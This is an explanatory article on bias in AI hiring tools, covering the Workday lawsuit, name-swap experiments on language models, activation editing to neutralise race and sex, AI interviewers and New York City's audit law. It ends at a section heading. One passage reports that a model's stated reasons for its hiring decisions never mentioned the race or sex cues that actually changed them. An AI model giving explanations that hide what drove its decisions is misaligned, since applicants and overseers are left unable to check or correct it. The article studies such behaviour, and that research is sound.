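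The plaintiffs still have to prove that the software scored them, that it gave protected groups lower scores, and that those scores kept them from getting interviews. Workday could then try to show that the scores fairly measure who can do the job. No ruling so far has addressed that defense.

### Federal enforcement and private lawsuits

The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024, but the federal government has since largely abandoned disparate-impact claims like his. In April 2025, less than a month before Lin approved the age collective, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws and regulations to the extent they include disparate-impact liability. That September, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC would close pending complaints based only on disparate impact.

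The order argued that employers who fear being sued over unequal results will start hiring by race to even them out. That can happen, and it would be disparate treatment. But an employer can often reduce a disparity without considering anyone's race, for example by no longer scoring applicants on gaps in employment.

An executive order can't repeal a law passed by Congress, so applicants can still sue over disparate impact. The order also doesn't cover disparate treatment, so the EEOC could still pursue a company that programmed an age limit into its software, as iTutorGroup allegedly did. But it is unlikely to pursue one whose software had learned to mark down applicants from women's colleges. Challenging that kind of bias is now mostly up to private plaintiffs and the states, which makes the California ruling more important.

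Private lawsuits are a slow substitute for EEOC enforcement. The EEOC can demand a company's records before it sues anyone, whereas Mobley had to survive several attempts to dismiss his case and still does not have the bias tests. Few rejected applicants could afford to sue alone, so the class-action decision may determine whether most of them have any remedy.

### What employers gain and who pays for it

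Employers use these tools because they receive more applications than they can read. Sellers cites a survey by MyPerfectResume, a résumé-writing service, in which 73% of employers said they used AI in hiring decisions. Half said their tools automatically rejected "up to 50%" of applications before anyone read them, so the actual share could be much lower.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for one job and 100 of them could do it well. Reading every application for five minutes would take 83 hours. The employer instead reads only the 200 that the software ranks highest, which takes 17 hours, and finds 60 of the 100 good candidates. This saves 66 hours and still leaves the employer with far more good candidates than it needs. The other 40 good candidates lose their chance because of the software's mistakes, and the employer has little reason to find out who they are.

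One such mistake may not matter much to an applicant who can try elsewhere. But suppose ten employers each overlook a good applicant 40% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten overlook the same person is about 1 in 10,000. If they all use the same software with the same settings, it could be as high as 40%. Workday says that each customer configures the software for itself. The more those settings differ, the less likely one person is to be shut out everywhere.

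A human recruiter would not necessarily be fairer. Someone with 1,000 résumés to get through will skim them, perhaps looking for familiar universities, which are stand-ins too. Amazon's tool learned its preferences from the results of human decisions.

Whether treating applicants more equally makes the software less accurate depends on what it predicts. In the example of the women's club, the program accurately predicted whom the recruiters had hired, but the women were just as good at the job. Ignoring the club would make the program worse at imitating the recruiters and better at finding good employees. Equal treatment and accuracy do conflict if a stand-in predicts job performance. A past medical leave might slightly raise the chance of another one, and an employer who ignores it may accept some extra absences so that people who have been ill can compete for work. Disability law already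 requires employers to accept some burdens of this kind.

An employer can estimate fairly quickly how many good applicants its software overlooks. In the example above, reading a random 50 of the 800 low-ranked applications would take about four hours and should turn up two or three people who could do the job well.

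## Experiments that change the name on a résumé

Mobley's lawyers have not obtained Workday's own bias tests, but anyone who can run a screening program can give it the same résumé under different names and compare the results. Economists developed this method to study human employers, and researchers have since used it on many language models. Some favored white or male applicants, and others favored Black or female ones.

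### What a changed name can show

In a correspondence experiment, researchers send employers applications that differ only in a clue, usually the name, to the applicant's race, sex or some other trait. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and reported in 2004 that those with names common among white Americans got 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often. The paper also cites a review of more than 140 such studies in 30 countries, which found that racial discrimination was widespread and had changed little over time.

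If an employer rejects more Black applicants than white ones, a difference in qualifications may explain it. A correspondence experiment rules out that explanation because both versions of the résumé list the same jobs, degrees and skills. A consistent difference in callbacks must come from the name or from something employers infer from it.

However, a name can suggest income, education and citizenship as well as race, and a "white" name may be a weak signal of race. Keita and colleagues asked four language models to identify the group behind each résumé from its name and other clues. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time but only 8% of the white versions, for which they usually answered that they could not tell.

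Comparing two names also doesn't show whether a model would score a résumé differently with no name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added a nameless version, which some models scored higher than the versions with men's and women's names and others scored lower.

A program can also pass the test and still be biased, because treating names equally doesn't rule out disparate impact. For example, a program that marks down résumés that mention a women's club would give Emily and Ryan the same score if both résumés mentioned the club, or if neither did.

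### Ranking by similarity and scoring by chatbot

In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested software that ranks résumés by their similarity to a job description. To measure similarity, the software turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers.

Wilson and Caliskan found that three such models favored white-associated names in 85% of cases and never favored Black men's names over white men's, according to *BiasLab* (2026). The models favored women's names in only 11% of cases. These percentages show how often the models favored a group, but not by how much.

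*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a later simulation that used the same method. When the software compared white and Black applicants, about 83% of the résumés in the top-ranked tenth were from white applicants. The résumés also listed student and heritage organizations, so the name was not the only clue to race.

Ranking can turn a tiny difference in score into a large difference in outcome. Suppose 20 equally good résumés have similarity scores spread evenly between 0.800 and 0.802. A name that lowers the score by 0.001 moves an applicant down about ten places, which may keep a recruiter from opening the résumé.

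In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Jiafu An and colleagues put randomly chosen names on about 361,000 résumés and told a chat model, OpenAI's GPT, to score each one from 0 to 100. Women received higher scores and Black men received lower ones, though the differences were only about 1% to 2%.

An audit of race alone could miss this pattern. Suppose Black women score 2 points more than white men, and Black men score 2 points less. With equal numbers of each, the average Black applicant scores the same as a white man, even though the software disadvantages every Black man.

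### Fourteen models with the same task

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 chat models a task based on the experiments with human employers. A model read a few details of a real entry-level job posting and one applicant's profile, then answered "yes" or "no" to inviting the applicant for a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name.

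GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. In the other 22,628 pairs, the name made no difference. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favor of white applicants. This is about the same as the gap in the experiment with 83,000 applications to human employers.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favored white applicants. Nine favored Black applicants, although two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear difference.

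| Model | Released | Gap in callback rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.1 points for white applicants |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.6 points for Black applicants |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.0 points for Black applicants |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | No clear difference |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No clear difference |

The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 newer models tested favored women, one of them by 5.8 points.

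Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, and suggest that developers' later training against discrimination first overcorrected and then became more accurate. That is plausible, but only one of their models dates from 2023, so they cannot show that its bias was typical of the time. The two Llama models came out four months apart but gave quite different results, which suggests that size or other training details also matter. To test the explanation directly, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after its safety training.

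### Adding a company's careers page

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found much larger gaps in interview rates when they made the task more realistic. They started with short prompts and real résumés from information technology workers. Each prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, such as a reminder about discrimination law. The gaps were close to zero, so the instructions appeared to work.

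Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for the open-source model Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favor of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points, despite the same instructions against bias. Women also gained an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one.

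The effects of small changes to the task were hard to predict. Asking the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The bias stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases on Meta's page about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which had seemed a likely cause.

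It is still unclear why adding company details to a prompt can make a model biased. Short prompts may resemble the bias tests that developers already train their models to pass, while detailed ones do not. An employer who tests a model with a short prompt could easily conclude that it is fair and then use it with a longer prompt that makes it biased.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the applicant's apparent race or sex. None of the model's explanations mentioned race or sex, so reading them would not have revealed why the decision changed. A rejected applicant who asked for reasons would have received a neutral-sounding answer.

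A preference for Black or female applicants is disparate treatment under US law, even if some people may think it makes up for the disadvantages those applicants face with human employers. It would also be a haphazard remedy, because it depends on details such as whether the prompt includes a company's careers page rather than on whether that company has ever discriminated.

### Editing the model's internal representations

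Instructions did not work reliably, so Karvonen and Marks changed the models themselves. As a language model processes a text, each layer produces numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. They looked for the part of these activations that tracks race or sex and neutralized it.

1. They ran the model on short invented scenarios with white and Black people in them, and averaged the activations for each group.
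2. They used the difference between the two averages to find a direction in the activations that corresponds to race.
3. They found the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model read a real résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint along that direction and left everything else alone.

For one trait, the edit is:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original list of activations, u is the direction for race (with length 1), v · u measures how far along that direction the résumé lies, and b is the midpoint. Suppose the white scenarios average 6 along the direction and the Black scenarios average 2, so b is 4. A résumé at 5.5 is 1.5 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 1.5u and moves it to 4. Every résumé ends up at 4, so later layers can no longer use this direction to tell applicants apart.

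In the four edited open-source models, the gaps fell to under 1 percentage point in most tests and under 2.5 in all. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

The edit also worked when the clue to race was a college. With Meta's details in the prompt, the unedited models favored applicants affiliated with two historically Black institutions, Howard University and Morehouse College, over those affiliated with Georgetown and Emory. Deleting names from the résumés would not have prevented this. Mobley studied at Morehouse, so these models would have been biased in his favor, but that is not evidence about Workday's software.

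An employer can make this edit only if it can change the model's internal workings, so customers who use GPT-4o or Claude over the internet would need the developer to do it. Karvonen and Marks tested only two races and two sexes, and the prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions. A general knowledge test doesn't show whether an edited model is still good at choosing employees, so an employer would have to check that separately.

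### Why the results point in different directions

The results differ partly because the screening methods differ. Wilson and Caliskan's software compared texts, and it may have learned associations between names and occupations from its training text. Chat models answer questions about whom to interview, and developers train them not to discriminate in such answers. That training may have removed the older bias from some models and reversed it in others.

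Which sex a model favors also depends on what researchers ask it to do. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 1% to 2.8%, whether the prompt told it to act as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert. In the recruiter role, GPT-4o-mini's average estimate was $899 higher for men. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that most newer models favored women for interviews. The same employer's software could therefore invite more women to interviews and then suggest paying them less.

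But Keita and colleagues had changed more than the name. Their female versions used words such as "empathetic" and "people manager", while the male ones used words such as "decisive" and "technical lead". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, they varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-style descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while a man's name, title and pronouns raised it in four. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

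This makes the study a weaker test of names but perhaps more useful for understanding real applications. If women more often describe themselves as supportive and men as decisive, a program that rewards decisiveness will favor men even when their names are hidden. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the words predict anything about the work, which the experiment did not test.

Some measured differences may have little to do with race or sex. When a model compares two applicants, it may choose whichever comes first. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit in which ties and order effects were as large as the demographic differences. Careful researchers therefore show the model each pair in both orders and repeat identical requests to see how much the answers vary by chance. The paper also describes mixed results from India. One study found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names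 more often. Another changed the names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect of caste, sex or region.

### Applications written by AI

Applicants now use language models to write résumés, and employers use them to read those résumés. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether a model favors its own writing. They had several models produce new versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots became common. Most models preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality.

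Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. The researchers tried telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, and they tried a vote that included smaller models, which are worse at recognizing their own writing. These remedies reduced the preference for AI-written résumés by 17% to 63%. The instruction therefore helped somewhat, whereas Karvonen and Marks found instructions against racial and sex bias unreliable.

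An applicant who uses a different model from the employer's may also be at a disadvantage, though probably a smaller one. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine models score them from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the average scores of the most and least favored writing models differed by about one point. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the most favored model's advantage over the average shrank from 0.45 points to 0.12. A strong match for the job raised scores far more, by about 2.25 points on the CV alone.

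Even so, small advantages can decide close cases. In the worst combination of models, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of which model had written their letters. The evaluators consistently gave lower scores to letters from two small models that people can run free on a laptop. Applicants without a paid subscription might therefore be at a disadvantage, although companies also offer free chatbots. An audit that checks only race and sex would not detect this disadvantage.

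### Reviewers who followed biased recommendations

Many employers respond to worries about biased software by keeping a person in charge of the decision. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. To find out how much protection human review gives, they had 528 people in the United States choose candidates with the help of a simulated AI system.

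Each participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all about equally qualified, so anyone who chose three of these four had to choose two from one group. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, which let the researchers discard answers from people who were not paying attention. The table shows the results for high-paying jobs.

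| The AI's recommendations | Share favoring white candidates | Chance that a participant chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased toward white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| No white candidates | 0% | 9% |

The participants followed moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only slightly. Even people who called the recommendations poor or unimportant changed their choices in some conditions.

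This is strong evidence that recommendations can pass on bias, but it probably overstates how readily people abandon their own judgment. The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants gave up little by using the AI's opinion as a tie-breaker. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have followed an obviously bad recommendation. Most participants also weren't experienced recruiters. But real recruiters often have less than a minute per résumé, and many of the applicants they choose between are similar.

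Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, a timed sorting task used here to measure how quickly people connected racial groups with high or low status. Those who took it first were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the usual stereotype for the job. But none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant, and people's scores on the test did not predict their choices. If the test helped at all, it may have done so simply by making people think about race.

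Some people found obvious bias easier to resist. Among those who said the recommendations were unimportant, recommendations that matched familiar stereotypes (white candidates for well-paid jobs and others for badly paid ones) changed choices by only 4% on average. Equally extreme recommendations in the opposite direction changed them by 49%. Recruiters trained to look only for familiar stereotypes could therefore miss the kind of bias Karvonen and Marks found.

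Making it easy to disagree with the software may also help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A recruiter is in a similar position if they can accept a ranking with one click but have to write a justification for changing it.

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 searches for job candidates by professional recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its AI software suggested candidates, and recruiters could look at the suggestions or go straight to their own search. The AI's lists were less balanced between men and women than those of recruiters working alone. The most balanced lists came from recruiters who looked at the suggestions first and then searched for more candidates themselves.

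The Danish recruiters could add people the software had missed, while the American participants had to choose from the same five candidates. Jobindex also hides names, photos and sex, and its recruiters typically looked at dozens of CVs for each job. They decided when to use the suggestions, so the jobs with and without suggestions may have differed in other ways. The study suggests that human review works better when reviewers search independently, but only a randomized trial could confirm this. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) proposes a trial in which some reviewers work alone and others see the AI's prediction, with or without evidence for it.

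### AI interviewers and 70,000 applicants

Most of these experiments used invented applicants or stopped at a shortlist. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) followed real applicants into the job. They worked with a recruitment company on about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service work in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants who passed an initial screening to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. A human recruiter always made the hiring decision, after reviewing the interview and a standardized test.

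The AI interviews led to job offers for 9.73% of applicants, compared with 8.70% for human interviews. That is an increase of 12%, or about one extra offer for every 97 applicants. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month.

Much of the last two increases came from the extra offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were only about 6% more likely to start work, and 6% more likely to still be employed after a month. This is still good news for the company, because if it had hired more people by lowering its standards, retention would probably have fallen. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) reported no decline in productivity either. They think the AI helped because its interviews were more consistent and drew out more relevant information.

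When applicants had a choice, 78% picked the AI interviewer. They rated the two kinds of interview about equally, though they found the AI less natural. But 5% ended the interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and 7% of AI interviews had technical problems. Recruiters also needed about twice as long to review the AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. After the trial, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the recruitment company. He and Henkel had registered their plans in advance, which limits their ability to pick favorable results afterwards.

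Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, tested AI interviews for junior technical jobs. Some recruiters saw only résumés and an automatic résumé score, while others also saw a report from an AI interview. A hiring manager who did not know which recruiters had seen the reports then interviewed the candidates the recruiters chose. Of those chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others. Because the experiment was small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 34 percentage points.

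The reports may have helped by exposing exaggeration. In a second experiment, about 21% of the applicants who completed the AI interview had listed at least one required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent expert who checked 60 recordings agreed with 96% of the AI's skill classifications.

### Why better average hiring does not settle fairness

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a company, and 100 of them have an accent that its speech recognition software handles badly. Human interviewers give offers to 10% of applicants in both groups, 100 offers in all. The company then switches to an AI interviewer, which leads to offers for 12% of the majority and 4% of the people with the accent. Total offers rise by 12% to 108 + 4 = 112, the same increase as in Jabarian and Henkel's trial, but applicants with the accent are now less than half as likely to get an offer as they were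 before.

Nothing suggests that this happened in the Philippines. Applicants there reported sex discrimination about half as often after AI interviews (3.3%, compared with 6.0%). But these reports cover only what applicants noticed, and someone whom the software misheard might never learn why she was rejected. To find out, an employer has to compare results for each group, including groups too small to change the average.

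A test for hiring bias also has to count the people who drop out before anyone evaluates them. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised three technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They randomly assigned applicants to different kinds of interview or to none. Asking applicants to record answers on a website, without talking to anyone, cut the share who continued by 53%, compared with 20% for a live online interview. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, and many of the best-qualified applicants also dropped out.

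Avery and colleagues had both professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool score 1,019 completed interviews. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on the AI's shortlists than on the recruiters', and the share of applicants from underrepresented racial minorities was over 7 points higher. The AI's scores also predicted applicants' careers a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did, though careers depend partly on the decisions of other employers, who may discriminate.

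An employer could keep more of its female applicants by using AI scoring without recorded interviews. If it adopted both and looked only at its shortlist, it might see more women than before and not notice how many had dropped out.

Better selection also takes up applicants' time. In Aka and colleagues' first experiment, 4,323 people applied for four advertised positions. The company invited all of them to an AI interview lasting 30 to 40 minutes, and 1,108 completed it. Those interviews took applicants about 650 hours in total, nearly all of it spent by people who would not get one of the jobs. A company that uses human interviewers has a reason to interview only people with a real chance, because each interview takes an employee's time. With an AI interviewer, it can invite everyone at little expense to itself.

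## New York City's audit law and the conflict between measures of fairness

In 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software. The city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. The law makes employers publish a few figures from their records. Those records are needed to learn how a model treats real applicants, because changing the name on a résumé only shows how it treats invented ones.

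### What employers have to do

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains the three main duties of an employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion.

- An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year.
- The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website.
- At least 10 business days before using the tool, the employer must tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so, and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses.

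Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law puts no duties on vendors such as Workday, although most employers rent their tools from one. The audit only has to cover sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not have exposed the age limit that iTutorGroup allegedly programmed into its software, and it has no bearing on Mobley's age claim against Workday.

The law covers a tool if it uses machine learning or similar statistics to produce a score, tag, ranking or recommendation that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A recruiter who gives a software score and work experience equal weight is therefore outside the law,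 and the same program can be covered at one company but not at another.

This definition probably misses much of the software's influence, because reviewers may follow recommendations they are free to ignore, as participants did in Wilson and colleagues' experiment.

### How an auditor calculates an impact ratio

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest one:

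Impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

In the city's example of a résumé screener, the tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). White applicants have the highest rate, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The auditor makes separate comparisons for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

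Ratios for combinations of sex and race can show larger gaps than ratios for either alone. In another of the city's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.82 for women and 0.65 for Asian applicants, but 0.33 for Asian women.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. That share may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people and 16 of them are men, 4% of the women and 16% of the men get an interview, a ratio of 0.25.

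Under the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a practice disadvantages a group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the EEOC has called it "merely a rule of thumb". In small groups, one person can change the result. In the city's résumé example, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor could also leave this ratio out because the group makes up less than 2% of the data.

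Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking laws against discrimination.

### A tool that is fair by two measures and unfair by two others

Suppose 400 people from group A and 400 from group B apply for jobs at a large company. Half of group A and a quarter of group B are suitable for the work. A screening tool produces these results.

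| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Suitable applicants the tool selects | 160 | 80 |
| Unsuitable applicants the tool selects | 40 | 20 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 25% |
| Share of suitable applicants selected | 80% | 80% |
| Share of selected applicants who are suitable | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unsuitable applicants selected | 20% | 6.7% |

The impact ratio is 0.5, far below four-fifths. Yet suitable applicants have the same chance of being selected in both groups, and selected applicants are equally likely to be suitable. Unsuitable applicants in group A, however, are three times as likely to be selected as those in group B.

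No adjustment to the tool can make all these figures equal. Let p be the share of a group that is suitable, t the share of suitable applicants the tool selects, and v the share of its selections who are suitable.

1. In a group of N people, pN are suitable, and the tool selects tpN of them.
2. These people make up a share v of everyone it selects, so it selects tpN / v people in total.
3. The rest of its selections, (1 − v)tpN / v people, are unsuitable.
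4. The group contains (1 − p)N unsuitable people. Dividing the number in step 3 by this gives f, the share of unsuitable applicants the tool selects:

f = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

For group A, f is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. For group B, it is 1/3 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.067. If t and v are the same for both groups but p is not, f must differ, unless the tool never selects an unsuitable person or never selects a suitable one. From step 2, the selection rate is tp / v, so when t and v are equal across groups, the impact ratio is the ratio of the base rates, 0.25 / 0.5.

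*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved this kind of result for tools that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. When reoffending is more common in one group, an imperfect tool cannot be equally trustworthy for both groups and also have the same rates of false positives and false negatives in each. Unequal false positive rates matter more there than in hiring, because a defendant wrongly labeled dangerous may stay in jail, whereas an unsuitable applicant wrongly selected gets an interview. Applicants have more reason to care about t, their chance of selection if they are suitable.

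Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated, so that 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 are suitable. The average score of suitable people should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of unsuitable people.

The proof is short enough to follow with the numbers above. Call the average score of unsuitable people x and that of suitable people y. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its share of suitable people:

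- Group A: 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5
- Group B: 0.75x + 0.25y = 0.25

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. The tool would have to predict perfectly, giving every suitable person a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. Without perfect prediction, the three conditions can all hold only if the base rates are equal.

The company could still raise the impact ratio to 0.8 by selecting more people from group B or fewer from group A. If it kept selecting 200 people from group A, it would need to select 160 from group B, at least 60 of whom would be unsuitable. If it kept selecting 100 from group B, it could select only 125 from group A and would reject at least 75 suitable people there, instead of 40. The most direct method, a lower cutoff score for group B, is illegal in the United States if the groups differ by race or sex.

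A low ratio is therefore a reason to examine a tool, but doesn't prove that it is unfair. A high ratio proves little either, since a tool that picks 40% of each group at random has a ratio of 1. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that civil rights law provides a better test for any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" The New York audits don't check this.

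### Who counts as suitable

So far the example has treated the base rates as facts, but an employer would usually have to estimate them from managers' ratings or past hiring decisions, which may be biased.

Suppose half of each group is suitable, but managers recognize only half of the suitable people in group B. The records then show a base rate of 25% for group B, as before, and the tool still appears to find 80% of the suitable people in both groups. In reality, group B has 200 suitable applicants and the tool selects only 100 people, so it finds at most 50% of them. Checking the tool against the employer's records would not reveal this. The impact ratio of 0.5 would at least give a reason to investigate, which is probably the best argument for publishing it.

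The impossibility results still hold in this case, but they apply to the records, not to the applicants' real abilities. If the true base rates are equal, a better measure of suitability can remove the conflict.

Sometimes base rates do differ, for example because one group has had less access to training. They also depend on who applies. If the company advertised more widely and attracted another 200 unsuitable people from group B, the tool would select about 13 of them. The company would interview more people from group B, but its impact ratio would fall from 0.5 to about 0.38.

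### Less discriminatory tools

Another reply is that an employer may be able to reduce the disparity without losing accuracy. Developers can often train many models on the same data that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individual applicants, so the employer may find one with a smaller disparity.

| | First tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants selected from A and B | 160 and 80 | 150 and 90 |
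| Unsuitable applicants selected from A and B | 40 and 20 | 30 and 30 |
| Selection rates for A and B | 50% and 25% | 45% and 30% |
| Impact ratio | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Both tools select 300 people, of whom 240 are suitable, so the company has no business reason to prefer the first. In court, even if an employer shows that a tool with a racial or sexual disparity is related to the job, applicants can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that works as well with less disparity.

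The second tool, however, selects 90% of the suitable people in group B but only 75% of those in group A, so ten suitable people in group A lose their chance. An alternative is easier to defend if it reduces the disparity by making fewer mistakes. A program that ignored women's clubs on résumés might do this.

A developer searching for such a tool needs to know applicants' race and sex, at least for testing. If the developer tries a hundred models and keeps the one with the best ratio, that ratio will be partly luck and may be worse for the next applicants. Gerchick and colleagues mention a dishonest version, "discrimination-hacking", in which someone chooses data or models to make the published figures look good. Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to look for a better tool.

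### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the fall of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search employers' websites for audits, as job seekers might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so other employers may behave differently.

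The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and some may have sent notices by email. Others may have decided that the law did not cover them, because its definition of a covered tool lets employers judge how much weight they give a score. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether there should have been one.

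Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The law cannot penalize them for a bad ratio, but the ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination. Wright and colleagues calculated a maximum fine of $547,500 a year and noted that a discrimination case could cost much more. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the students began.

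Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. In the earlier sample, 2.3% of ratios were that low, but a full audit contains 23 ratios. If low ratios occur at that rate and are scattered at random, roughly four audits in ten will include at least one. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone.

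Missing information was a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the city does not allow auditors to infer it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If the tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x more applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies in this range:

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

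Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the true rate for Black applicants would be 45 / 150 = 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. The figure was 28% under the milder assumption that the unidentified people were distributed like everyone else.

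Some audits did not use data from real applicants. The law allows test data when an employer has too few records, and one auditor used scores from a random number generator, which can't show how the tool treats people.

### The comptroller's review

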